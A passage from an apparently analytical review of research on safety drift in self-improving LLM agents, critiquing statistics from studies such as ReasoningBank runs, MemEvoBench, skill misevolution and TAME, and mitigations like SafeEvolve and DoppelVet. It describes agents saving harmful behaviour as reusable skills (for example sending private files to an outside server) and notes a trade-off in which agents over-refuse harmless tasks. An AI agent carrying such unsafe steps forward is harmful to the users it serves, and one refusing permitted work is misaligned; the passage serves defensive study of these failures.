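Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent for more than 800 update steps on harmless tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The agent used Qwen3-32B with ReasoningBank's growing memory of lessons. Its attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%. They attribute the rise to "gradual, compounding shifts" in the agent's behaviour.

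A rise of about 3 points in one run is weak evidence of any change, let alone compounding. The web portion of the benchmark has 657 cases, so each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of nearly 3. Using the same cases each time reduces that error somewhat. The researchers note that the rate never returned to its starting level, but this could also happen if the first measurement was low by chance. The results from the other models make a real rise more plausible.

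Even if the rise is real, it does not show that existing errors made later edits worse, because steady accumulation of about 0.4 points per 100 updates would produce the same final rate. In the shorter household runs, all seven models' rates rose early and then levelled off rather than accelerating. The agent retrieves only three lessons at each step, however many it has stored, which may limit the harm.

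The design also leaves out an important way unsafe behaviour could build up. An agent that had become more willing to carry out harmful requests could not learn from doing so, because all the learning tasks were harmless.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, uses "compound" in another sense, for losses that shrink with each generation. It calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation removes about 40% after 50 generations ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). The first generation loses 1 percentage point and the fiftieth about 0.6, which corresponds to $c = 1$ and $r = -0.01$ in the loss equation. The 1% is an illustrative figure that was not measured.

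Unsafe edits do not always last. Duan and colleagues put each of 464 programs through ten rounds of updates, keeping or rejecting each update by task score. Safety degraded at some point in 30.4% of the runs, but only 7.8% ended in a degraded state. About three quarters of the affected runs recovered, even though the task score did not measure safety. When safe and unsafe programs score equally, a run may drift from unsafe to safe as well as from safe to unsafe.

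Feedback that favours risky behaviour could make recovery less likely. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for three rounds and stored each answer in memory for the next. In one version, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but inconvenient answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of unsafe answers went from 83% to 87% to 90% with this feedback and from 82% to 84% to 81% without it, so the gap grew from 1 point to 9. For Qwen3-235B, the gap grew from zero to 8.3 points and then shrank to 6.2.

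This comes closer to testing for compounding, because unsafe answers could influence later ones. But the memories contained misleading entries from the start, and three rounds are too few to tell whether the damage would keep growing.

### When an agent learns from harmful tasks

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out harmful requests and save what they did as skills. A skill can combine a useful procedure with an unsafe step. For example, it might set up a project and also send private files to an outside server. A later user who asks only for the useful part may get both.

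The researchers call this skill misevolution. It requires three things:

- the final library contains an unsafe skill
- the agent retrieves that skill in a fresh session
- the agent does harm there that it would not have done with its original library

Each test has 21 tasks in seven blocks of three. The first, third and fifth blocks contain harmful requests, and the second, fourth and sixth contain related harmless ones. The agent's skill library changes after each of these six blocks. The researchers then clear everything except the library and give the agent the seventh block, three harmless tasks, in a fresh session. A control agent attempts the same 21 tasks with its original library throughout.

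Mao and colleagues ran 25 such tests for each of 21 combinations of agent and updating method. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the fresh session, and 15 did harm in that session. The count of 15 is slightly too high, because one of those combinations did harm on only one task out of 75, the same as its control.

On average, the agents did harm on 13.1% of fresh-session tasks. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%. The controls stayed near zero in both cases. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose safety tests contained harmful requests, because Mao and colleagues' fresh sessions did not.

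Task feedback can favour unsafe skills. One method in the study, SkillsVote, learns from successes, and a completed harmful request counts as a success. EvoSkill learns from failures, and a refusal counts as a failure to fix. Agents using EvoSkill did harm on 25% to 31% of fresh-session tasks. In this study, SkillOpt's validation check also rewarded completing harmful requests, but agents using SkillOpt did no harm in the fresh session, so feedback that rewards harm does not always lead to later harm.

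Most of the damage came from the first few harmful tasks. For two of the combinations, the researchers stopped the agent's learning after different numbers of harmful tasks. Harm in the fresh session averaged 16.0% with no harmful tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The first three tasks therefore added about 6 percentage points each, and the next six added 1 point each. The same combinations averaged only 4.0% in the harmless-only experiment, well below the 16.0% here, so these levels may not be comparable with the main results. But harm again appears to rise early and then level off.

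An unsafe skill learned early can still cause harm for longer. When the harmful tasks came first, agents did harm on 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning, compared with 19.8% when the harmful tasks came last. The number of harmful acts can therefore keep rising even if the library gets no worse.

### Removing unsafe steps

Mao and colleagues' mitigation, SafeEvolve, checks skills when a method writes them and when the agent uses them. One model gives each new skill a risk score and marks its unsafe parts. Another can delete or narrow those parts but cannot add text. SafeEvolve ranks skills by usefulness minus risk. When a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve adds a count against every skill the agent retrieved, and it retires skills with too many counts.

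These are the fresh-session results for an agent called OpenClaw, averaged over two updating methods:

| Version | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, but judged only by usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with extra checks on usefulness | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

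The version without safety signals achieved 13.3 of SafeEvolve's 17.3-point reduction in harm. Judging skills by usefulness can therefore count against some unsafe ones, perhaps because their unsafe steps also interfere with the task. The remaining difference is only six tasks out of 150 and could be due to chance. The safety signals had a clearer effect on retrieval, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

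SafeEvolve counts harmful outcomes against skills, which seemed to help during learning. Without this, harm on harmless learning tasks rose from 4.4% to 8.2%, although harm in the fresh session stayed at 4.0%. As with MemRL's rewards, a harmful outcome also counts against a safe skill if the agent retrieves it alongside an unsafe one.

### What TAME preserved

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, try to assign credit more precisely. After each task, a model estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to the outcome, as a number $c_i$ from 0 to 1. The system then updates the memory's reuse value:

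$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + 0.2\,c_i\,(r - Q_i)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the agent completed the task correctly and 0 otherwise. This is a moving average that gives outcomes more weight when the memory contributed more. TAME also gives each new memory a trust annotation, a written note about possible risks that the agent reads along with the memory.

The annotation does not affect $Q_i$. TAME first finds memories similar to the task, then picks those with the highest reuse values. A risky shortcut that completes the task will therefore rise in the ranking, and the only protection is that the agent may heed the warning.

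Cheng and colleagues tested whether agents remained trustworthy while learning from harmless tasks. The table shows the percentage of trustworthiness tests passed before and after learning. The tests cover safety, robustness and privacy, plus truthfulness and fairness where they apply.

| Model and subject | ReasoningBank | TAME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, science | 80.2 → 79.9 | 82.3 → 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, maths | 55.0 → 50.7 | 58.2 → 56.9 |
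| Qwen3-32B, tool use | 77.5 → 76.2 | 81.2 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 46.2 → 39.5 | 52.2 → 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2, science | 81.3 → 79.8 | 81.7 → 80.7 |
| GPT-5.2, maths | 69.0 → 67.3 | 70.4 → 71.1 |
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 75.8 → 58.1 | 76.2 → 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2, code | 84.6 → 84.4 | 85.7 → 84.7 |

TAME lost about 1 point on average and ReasoningBank lost 4.2, but over half of ReasoningBank's total loss came from GPT-5.2's tool use. Without that setting, the average losses are 0.7 and 2.3 points. TAME therefore preserved most of the agents' trustworthiness, though some losses aren't visible in the overall scores. For example, Qwen3-32B's privacy score in science fell from 78.5% to 70.9%.

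The trust annotations may have contributed little. When the researchers removed them from GPT-5.2's science memory, the score was 0.7 points lower after the first set of problems and the same after the second. Removing the contribution scores as well lowered the final score by only 0.5 points.

### A signal that counts against unsafe edits

To make an unsafe edit lose standing, a system needs a separate measure of the harm the edit causes. Marginal Advantage Accumulation's subtraction could supply one. Let $h(M, S)$ be the share of safety tests $S$ on which an agent with memory $M$ does harm. The safety effect of edit $i$ is then

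$$\delta_i^{\text{safe}} = h(M_i, S) - h(M, S)$$

where $M_i$ is the memory with the edit. The system would average these differences over batches and reject or remove the edit if the average rose above a set limit. It would have to keep this average separate from the task score, because otherwise a large gain in task success could outweigh an increase in harm.

DoppelVet makes a similar comparison but judges each edit once instead of keeping an average. It finds an alternative edit with the same task score but visibly different behaviour, runs both from the same starting point, and uses a model to judge whether the proposed edit is riskier. In the ten-round experiment, this cut the share of runs that ever degraded from 30.4% to 0.4%, and no run ended in a degraded state. It was less effective at choosing written memories for customer-service agents. Rule violations fell from 40 to 34 in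 176 conversations, a drop that could be due to chance.

Detecting an increase in rare harm takes many tests. If a memory edit raises the rate of harm from 1% to 2%, the agent needs about 1,200 independent attempts with the old memory and 1,200 with the new one before the difference reaches two standard errors. Tests chosen to expose the failures a particular edit is likely to cause would need fewer attempts.

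The tests must also include harmless requests, because a system that averaged only the harm score would favour edits that make the agent refuse everything. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.
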